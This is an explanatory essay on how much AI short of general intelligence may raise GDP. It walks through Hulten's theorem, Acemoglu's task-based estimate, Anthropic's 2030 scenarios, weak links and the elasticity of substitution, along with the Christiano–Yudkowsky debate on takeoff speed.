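# Why AI short of general intelligence may add little to GDP, and when it would add a lot

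## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much artificial intelligence will add to economic output before it can do everything people can do. One claim is that an AI that does one thing better than any human, in an industry that people otherwise run, may raise total output very little. The opposing claim is that the effect depends on how many different things AI can do, and that AI that could do enough of them would raise output a great deal, well before it matched people at everything.

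House-building illustrates the first claim. Suppose an AI draws better building plans than any architect, in seconds and for almost nothing. People still have to survey the plot, apply for permission, pour the foundations and run the wiring. If drawing the plans used to take two weeks of a forty-week project and 3 percent of its budget, the AI can save at most those two weeks and that 3 percent. The houses may well be nicer, but further progress in drawing plans will not make them noticeably quicker or cheaper to build.

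If the AI also priced the materials, prepared the permit application, scheduled the trades and drove the delivery lorries, and did similar work in hospitals, schools and freight depots, it would affect a much larger share of costs, and fewer slow steps would remain to limit its effect. AI might also make possible an activity that nobody spent money on before, such as a service that reads every contract a household signs, which hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to do. No existing production process would hold back a new activity, though it may have bottlenecks of its own.

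### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period. A loaf of bread is a final good, so it counts at its shop price, and the flour in it does not count again. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes it both as the number of people times their average income and as the total of everything the world produces, with each thing weighted by its value.

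Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined labour and capital that produce it. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 5 percent more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. If it bakes more only because it bought another oven, its TFP may not have risen. Some forecasts of AI's effect are for TFP and others are for GDP, and the two are easy to mix up. Higher productivity usually attracts investment, so GDP tends to rise by somewhat more than TFP.

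A task is one step of production, which a person or a machine can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples. It calls each performance of a task an "instance", because AI may review some contracts while people keep reviewing the rest. A task's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If a bakery spends 2,000 of its 100,000 pounds on bookkeeping, bookkeeping's cost share is 2 percent. Software has about the same share of the US economy, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

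Narrow AI performs one task or a few similar ones, however well. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines it similarly, as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a more demanding case, in which AI and advanced robots together can do every task a human can, including physical ones. This difference matters for GDP because AGI without robots could run a building firm's office but could not lay bricks.

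Breadth is the number of widely different tasks AI can take over, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has almost no breadth, while a system that does passable work as a bookkeeper, a translator and a travel agent has much more.

### Level and growth rate

AI could raise an economy's output once, or it could raise its growth rate permanently. If the economy normally grows by 2 percent a year, a one-time gain might add an extra 10 percent to output over ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. In the permanent case, growth might rise to 3 percent a year and stay there.

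| Output after | No AI | One-off 10 percent gain | Growth of 3 percent for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 years | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 years | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

The two cases look the same after ten years, but after a century one economy is more than twice the size of the other. Neither a decade of good growth figures nor a ten-year forecast could therefore show which kind of gain AI brings.

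Research is the usual candidate for a lasting effect on growth, because new ideas keep output per person rising. But in the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas without changing its long-run growth rate. Trammell and Korinek's survey of the theory, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, finds that in standard growth models AI can lower the growth rate, raise it permanently, or make growth accelerate without limit, depending on the model.

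### Two yardsticks

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. The period included the arrival of electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, and Jones observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist adds that it may have taken all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, a major new technology helps sustain the trend, and we should not expect it to raise growth above 2 percent.

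The trend could change, however. Trammell and Korinek point out that the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent, and Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth again.

The other yardstick is a test that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 for whether advanced AI arrives gradually. The arrival counts as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output has lately grown at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even the gradual outcome would be far outside modern experience.

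AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, checked the same pattern against history by looking for times when world output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the record since then favours Christiano's expectation that a slower doubling comes before a fast one.

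The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then suddenly show up in GDP. A reply to the post works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 percent to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only about 1 percent of human output, so AI alone nearly doubled total output over those four years. Ordinary human growth carries the total past a doubling, so Christiano's condition narrowly holds.

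It fails if AI output grows tenfold each year. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI output is an eighth of human output (the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25), and AI has added only that eighth over the preceding four years. This second case requires only faster growth in AI output from a small base, not a sudden breakthrough.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Christiano debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a long online chat. Christiano expected an economic boom before AGI. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes this view as predicting that the world will already look "pretty crazy" by the time AGI arrives, after several years of wild GDP growth. Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay near its trend until AGI. One reason was the narrow-AI claim itself, that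 world output depends on so many stages of production that a large improvement in one barely raises the total. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI out of large parts of the economy, and that generality would come suddenly. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined a week later, sided with Christiano. In the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman predicts that AI will produce "tons of economic value" before AGI, through systems that have weaker general intelligence but advantages such as huge experience. Shulman thought AI that could sell, coach manual workers and fill many other roles would more than double GDP, even if the sectors it could not improve took a growing share of spending. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman had listed only favorable factors and left out what could go wrong.

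GDP mattered to them mainly as a warning sign. Christiano and Shulman thought AGI would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, with enormous investment in the field and many groups holding systems nearly as good as the best. Yudkowsky thought the world would look ordinary until very late, and that one project might pull far ahead of everyone else with little notice. They disagreed mainly about the years just before AGI, and less about what would follow. Shulman also thought that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, in less than a year.

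### The economists' version

Economists debate many of the same questions, but usually focus on wages and growth rather than catastrophe. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the best-known sceptic, estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, or under 1 percent in total, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over ten years. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs gave a still higher forecast of just under 1.5 points a year on US labour productivity growth, for ten years after most businesses have adopted AI. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists their forecast alongside other published estimates.

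Jones is harder to place. He calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and takes faster growth seriously, but he expects "weak links" to delay it. These are tasks that limit total output because nothing else can replace them. In one future that Jones and Tonetti simulate, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. The writers who take explosive growth most seriously, among them Davidson, Anton Korinek and the research group Epoch AI, focus on AI that automates both producing goods and discovering ideas.

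*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Weak links probably explain much of the divide, but they cannot explain all of it. Korinek and colleagues ran three scenarios through a single model, all with weak links because tasks in the model substitute poorly for one another. GDP in 2030 still ranged from 1.6 percent to 32 percent above its path without AI. The low scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, the middle one, at 8.3 percent, resembles the forecasts of banks and consultants, and the high one is in line with the literature on explosive growth.

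The scenarios differ mostly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the high scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, still below the 19 percent in Christiano's test. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, so the exercise shows how strongly growth depends on AI's breadth and adoption, but not which scenario is likely.

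### Capability, output and danger

How capable AI is, how much it adds to GDP and how dangerous it is are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Some popular definitions blur the two. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Software could therefore meet that definition while GDP barely changed, because few firms had adopted it.

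AI can also be dangerous without adding much to GDP. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to ruin the whole chain. An AI with superhuman skill at software engineering might add little to GDP while the rest of the economy stayed the same, but a malicious user could still use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI could push events past a point of no return before growth accelerated, so anyone watching GDP for a warning would see it too late.

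## How a task's share of spending limits the gain

In the house-building example, free plans save at most the 3 percent of the budget that drawing them used to take. Economists extend this reasoning to whole economies with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, an economy's TFP rises by the cost share of the affected tasks multiplied by the proportion by which their cost falls:

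TFP gain ≈ cost share × cost saving

Suppose a step of production costs 0.5 percent of GDP and AI makes it 40 percent cheaper. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the country spends about $150 billion a year on the step, and AI saves $60 billion of that. The $60 billion had paid for people, offices and machines that the step no longer needs. They move to other work, where they produce roughly what employers pay for them, so output grows by about $60 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP.

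The calculation doesn't require knowing where the step sits in the production chain or which industries buy its output. Competing firms have already arranged production as cheaply as they can, so when one cost falls slightly, rearranging the rest of production adds very little to the gain. When a cost falls a lot, the rearranging matters, and the formula becomes less accurate.

The gain comes only once, so spread over ten years it adds just 0.02 points a year to growth.

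If AI affects many tasks, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each task. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and note that most studies of AI's effect on productivity use it. The projections they cite still range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) starts with ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Weighting occupations by their total wages, Acemoglu finds that 20 percent of US labour tasks are exposed to AI. Employers would not find it worthwhile to use AI for all of these tasks. Acemoglu puts the share that AI can profitably perform within ten years at 23 percent, a figure taken from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues.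 This amounts to 4.6 percent of all tasks.

On those tasks Acemoglu expects labour costs to fall by 27 percent, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Labour makes up a little over half of what the tasks cost, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. The estimate is then a multiplication:

20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

TFP is 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. With the investment this attracts, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation, the rise could reach 1.56 percent. Acemoglu adds that this extra investment comes out of consumption, so it raises GDP without making people better off.

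Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66 percent may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI can learn them mostly by imitating people. Acemoglu classes at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. Under these assumptions, which he calls speculative, the average saving drops by a fifth and the total falls to 0.53 percent.

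The published figures are slightly lower than the 0.71 and 0.55 percent in the April 2024 draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that 0.71 percent was the total for a decade, since it is easy to mistake for an annual figure.

The 20 percent exposure figure is at the low end. Korinek and colleagues use the same ratings for their three scenarios and treat 20 percent as the bottom of the range, 30 percent as the middle and 50 percent as near the top. The ratings also include no timeline, so they can't show how much of the exposed work AI will take on within ten years.

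The 23 percent looks like the weakest assumption. It comes from computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built around its own task. A single language model can do thousands of tasks, and a firm can try it on a new task for the price of a subscription. If AI were worth using on every exposed task, the estimate would rise from 0.66 to 2.9 percent with nothing else changed.

The 27 percent saving has held up better. Korinek and colleagues use field trials and data from leading firms, some of it from 2025 and 2026. Their lowest scenario has a saving of 26 percent per task, and their highest starting value is 36 percent. An analysis of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, implied a much larger saving of about 80 percent. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms, to stay in line with the trials.

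### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reached their estimate of 0.7 points a year by putting their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula. Their result is roughly ten times Acemoglu's, but three moderately more optimistic judgements are enough to produce that difference because the formula multiplies them. To illustrate with numbers that are not Aghion and Bunel's own, if 50 percent of tasks were exposed, 60 percent of those were worth automating and the total saving were 23 percent, the formula would give 6.9 percent over a decade.

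Aghion and Bunel also estimate the effect by comparing AI with past technological revolutions, and get 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This supports their first figure only if readers accept that AI will matter about as much as those technologies did.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapted Acemoglu's framework to individual industries, assuming slow, medium or fast adoption of AI. Their SUERF policy brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, projects 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan.

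Most of these results are several times Acemoglu's but still far below the 15 percent annual growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### Forecasts that hold AI's abilities fixed

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, in effect assumes AI will not improve. All three project how far AI's existing capabilities will spread. Their forecasts could therefore be accurate about the AI of 2024 but badly wrong about 2034.

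The exposure ratings in Acemoglu's paper already allow for expected improvements in AI, including better computer vision and new software built on language models. Acemoglu also tries cheaper computer chips and, separately, the larger savings found in a programming experiment, and the total gain stays around 0.9 percent. The paper leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science, because Acemoglu thinks advances on that scale are unlikely within ten years. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu said he would reconsider if AI tools could automate about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks.

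Cunningham's objection therefore applies only partly to the exposed share, but fully to the saving per task. The 27 percent saving comes from experiments published in 2023, and in the main estimate it stays constant for a decade.

Jones and Tonetti show that a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at the moment of the switch. It saves money afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Historically, the gap has been at least 5 percentage points a year. Acemoglu calls this kind of gain the "deepening" of automation and sets it aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is a good reason to ignore further progress in those older tasks, but not in the tasks that AI itself takes over.

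If AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent on Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, and those costs then fall by 5 percent a year for ten years, the final saving is 56 percent. The table shows how this and some larger changes affect the estimate.

| Acemoglu's estimate with one change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 56 percent instead of 27 | 1.4% |
| Labour on the affected tasks becomes free | 2.5% |
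| AI is worth using on every exposed task | 2.9% |
| AI takes on 40 percent of all tasks | 5.8% |

Making AI better at the same tasks can add at most 2.5 percent, because labour on those tasks accounts for only about 2.5 percent of all costs. At Acemoglu's threshold of 40 percent, the gain is almost nine times the original estimate, even though AI is no better at any task than it was in the 2023 experiments. So freezing AI's abilities matters much more if it stops AI from spreading to new kinds of work than if it only stops AI from improving at its current ones.

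### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' model separates what AI can do from how much people use it. Their version of the formula has four factors:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × gain per instance

In the substantial scenario, the middle of the three, the calculation is 60% × 30% × 40% × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. The last factor is in natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that costs fall by 36 percent. Two further inputs are how much of AI use replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI automates.

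| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP above path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

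GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario, a bigger difference than in Acemoglu's main estimate. When AI replaces workers, the economy needs more machines and computing power to do their tasks, and this investment adds to output. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would without AI.

Three inputs together explain the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks is 2.5 times as large, use is 3 times as high and the gain per instance is 2.7 times as large, which makes the TFP gain about 20 times as large. Doubling any one input doubles the gain, so the formula gives no basis for ranking them, and Korinek and colleagues don't rank them either.

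Use has the most room to grow, though. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI about 10 percent of the times they did a task it affected, so use could rise tenfold. The share of tasks AI affects could rise only about four and a half times, from 14 percent to 62 percent, which is all the cognitive work in the economy, because their model leaves out robots. Korinek told Michigan Public (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

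The other assumptions matter less. When Korinek and colleagues vary how readily investors supply more capital as returns rise, the extreme scenario's GDP gain ranges from 21 to 43 percent. Faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise be, partly because research still depends on physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

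Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

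### The estimate with 2026 data

The 14 percent in Korinek and colleagues' model comes from a 2026 study in which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured how much people use Claude at work. They scored each occupation by the share of its working time that goes to tasks for which people use Claude significantly, and gave half weight to tasks Claude only assisted with. The average score was 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. Korinek and colleagues consider the 14 percent figure conservative because it ignores tasks with only light use and the data are from late 2025.

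This measurement can replace Acemoglu's first two inputs, since people presumably find AI worth using on tasks where they already use it a lot. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, the formula gives a gain of 14% × 14.4%, or 2.0 percent, if people used AI for every instance of those tasks. That is three times Acemoglu's ten-year total, with no improvement in AI and no new tasks. At the mid-2026 rate of about one instance in ten, the gain so far would be only 0.2 percent.

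AI use so far is close to Acemoglu's forecast but slightly ahead of it. AI performed about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (10 percent of 14 percent), while a steady climb to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent over the ten years from 2024 would have reached about 1.1 percent by then. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so being ahead of a steady climb this early suggests that the final share will be well above 4.6 percent. Even the modest scenario reaches 4 percent by 2030, four years before Acemoglu's decade ends. The 10 percent figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of firms, so this comparison is weak evidence.

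### Where the theorem fails

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes in existing tasks, in an economy where competition keeps prices close to costs. Powerful AI would make all of these conditions less likely to hold, and some of the resulting errors would overstate the gain while others would understate it.

If every task is essential, the formula tends to overstate the gain from large changes, because a task takes a smaller share of spending as it becomes much cheaper. The error is modest in Anthropic's scenarios. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 3.2 percent and the exact answer is 2.9 percent. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 15.5 percent after conversion from logarithms, while the full model, which includes a small contribution from research, gives 13.4 percent. The error would be much larger if AI became hundreds of times cheaper than people at a few tasks and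 did nothing else.

Activities that do not exist yet have no cost share, so the formula assigns them no value. Korinek and colleagues' model does include new tasks for people, but these only return some of the work that AI took to workers and add no output of their own. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than automation does, but expects some of them to be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

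A task's share of spending is a good guide to its value only if buyers pay about what it costs to produce a little more of it, and this condition is harder to assess. The most capable AI models are expensive to train and cheap to run, and only a few companies sell them, so those companies may be able to charge well above the running cost. High prices would keep some customers away, and the economy would then gain more from wider use of AI than AI's share of spending suggests. But AI could also help large firms in other industries drive out competitors and raise prices, which would cancel part of the gain.

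The $60 billion of extra output in the example at the start also depends on the freed workers finding other jobs. In the extreme scenario, many do not find one quickly, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in 2030. When Korinek and colleagues let wages in cognitive jobs adjust immediately, unemployment is only 3.1 percent and the GDP gain is 36.6 percent instead of 32.4 percent, but those wages end up 42 percent lower than without AI.

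## Why the remaining human tasks hold back output

Multiplying a task's cost share by the cost saving gives a good estimate of the gain in output when the change is small. When AI makes a task almost free, the gain also depends on how easily more of that task can make up for less of the others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ.

Take a café that serves eggs on toast, and suppose the price of eggs halves while bread costs the same. The café might put more eggs on each slice, but customers still want the toast. If σ is 0.3, the café uses about 23 percent more eggs per slice, and its spending on eggs falls by 38 percent relative to its spending on bread. If σ is 1, it uses twice as many eggs per slice and spends the same on them as before. If σ is 2, it uses four times as many and spends twice as much. (More exactly, σ is the percentage by which the ratio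 of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent.)

When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and no quantity of eggs can replace the toast. Jones and Tonetti assume that this is true of all the tasks in an economy. In their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

The weights α reflect each task's importance. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and Y behaves like the average speed of a journey with several legs. If one leg takes 2 percent of the travel time, making it instantaneous raises the average speed by about 2 percent, which is the most that speeding up that leg can add.

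### The weak-link formula

Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of one group of tasks, A, and leaves the rest, H, unchanged. Let r = (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1.

1. Before the change, Y^r = aA^r + hH^r, where a and h are the weights of the two groups.
2. In competitive markets, each group's share of spending equals its share of that sum. If A has cost share s, then hH^r = (1−s)Y^r.
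3. As A grows without limit, A^r shrinks to zero, because r is negative. Only H's term remains, so (new Y)^r = (1−s)Y^r.
4. Taking the root gives the result:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For a small cost share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which has a 2 percent cost share. The middle column of the table shows the results, extended to higher values of σ.

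| σ | Gain from limitless software | Gain if freed resources also move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 639% | 654% |

The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the programmers and computers now used for software stay there even though they are no longer needed. The right-hand column shows the gain if they move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, this triples the gain, which is still under 3 percent.

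Multiplying cost share by cost saving would give a gain of 2 percent for free software at any σ. The gains in the right-hand column are higher because people use more software when it costs nothing. The logarithmic version in Anthropic's scenarios overstates the gain because it treats a price of zero as an infinite saving.

In talks, Jones says that infinite software would make us just 2 percent richer. That figure assumes σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use in their main results, the gain would be less than half as large.

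At σ = 1, the denominator of the exponent σ/(1−σ) is zero and the gain becomes infinite. Software keeps its 2 percent share of spending however cheap it gets, so every doubling of software adds another 1.4 percent to output, without limit. But doubling total output this way would take 50 doublings of software, or about a quadrillion times as much of it.

This weakens one popular argument for weak links. Jones points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Even if σ were 1, 100 million times as much computing would raise output by only about 45 percent, given a 2 percent cost share. The trend in spending on computers is better evidence.

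### Slow industries take a growing share of spending

The same logic applies between industries. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that when some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all, the slow ones become more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. A barber today gives about as many haircuts per hour as one did fifty years ago. But barbershops have to pay enough to keep barbers from leaving for better-paid jobs in industries where productivity has risen, so haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions.

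The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The production function above gives almost exactly that figure if σ is 0.5 and the two industries start at equal size. Writing's share of spending then drops from 50 percent to 1 percent, so another 100-fold speedup in writing adds only 1 percent to output. In the real economy, according to the article, food and televisions have become cheaper in this way while health care and education take a growing share of income.

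Computers seem to follow the pattern too. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in the US private business sector rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now widespread. Jones (2025) describes a similar fall, from 3 to 2 percent of GDP, in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computers got cheaper.

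But the fall looks too small for σ = 0.3. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, which is probably conservative. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. Either σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers took over many new tasks, which kept their share up. Their model allows for the second explanation, which is surely at least part of the truth. So the falling share is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but not of how far below.

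### Does uneven innovation slow growth?

Baumol's effect is about prices and spending. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) propose in *Bottlenecks* that uneven progress also slows innovation. In their example, better engine software and safety sensors can't produce a much better car if batteries stay the same, so the carmaker's progress stalls until its battery supplier catches up.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007 by measuring how much productivity growth varied among each industry's suppliers. A doubling of that variance was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points a year slower in the industry itself. The variance rose over the period, and they estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 as it did.

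A shock that hits suppliers and their customers together could produce the same correlation. To guard against this, Acemoglu and colleagues also used technological progress outside the United States to predict the unevenness among suppliers, and got very similar results. They found the same pattern in patents, where prices can't explain it.

The data are a bigger problem. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the study's productivity dataset differs greatly from other datasets. They repeated the analysis with better but less detailed industry data and found that uneven innovation among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth". They call the harmful effect an intriguing conjecture but not a proven fact. The Gradient overstates the evidence when it cites the study as confirmation that uneven innovation has slowed productivity growth. The arithmetic of weak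 links doesn't depend on the study's result, but without that result there is much less reason to think that rapid AI progress would slow other industries down.

### When the quality of each step matters

Work can fail because one step is done badly, as well as because something is in short supply. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had gone stiff in the cold. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which a product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together.

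If a job has ten steps and a person does each one 95 percent as well as possible, the result is worth about 60 percent of its potential (0.95^10). An AI that does one step perfectly raises that to 63 percent, and one that does five perfectly raises it to 77 percent. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples of this, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe's steps or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

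Multiplying the steps is mathematically the same as setting σ to 1, which led to unlimited gains in the software example. Here the gains are limited because no step can be better than perfect. The O-ring model therefore fits work with a clear standard of success, such as sealing a rocket joint, better than it fits work like product design, where quality may have no upper limit.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. A worker has a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks, each done at 90 percent quality, which multiply to an overall quality of 66 percent. A machine takes over two of them and does them as well as the worker did. If having twice as long for the other two raises their quality to 95 percent, overall quality rises to 73 percent,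 making output 11 percent more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude from this that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so a firm may have to automate several together for the change to be worthwhile, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable, and that the usual exposure ratings, which add up tasks one at a time, will overstate how many workers AI displaces. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on TFP also adds up tasks one at a time, so it leaves out the gains from workers focusing on their remaining tasks, unless the experiments behind its cost savings captured them.

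### How well do economists know σ?

Nobody has measured σ for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Economists estimate this elasticity from how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10 percent and firms use 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5.

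When wages rise, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform and also give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the measured elasticity as an upper limit on σ.

The estimates vary a lot. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They argue that publication bias (some results are more likely to get published than others) and two common choices of method inflate this average, and that correcting for them lowers it to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Their choice of 0.3 for σ is reasonable but relies heavily on Gechert and colleagues' corrections.

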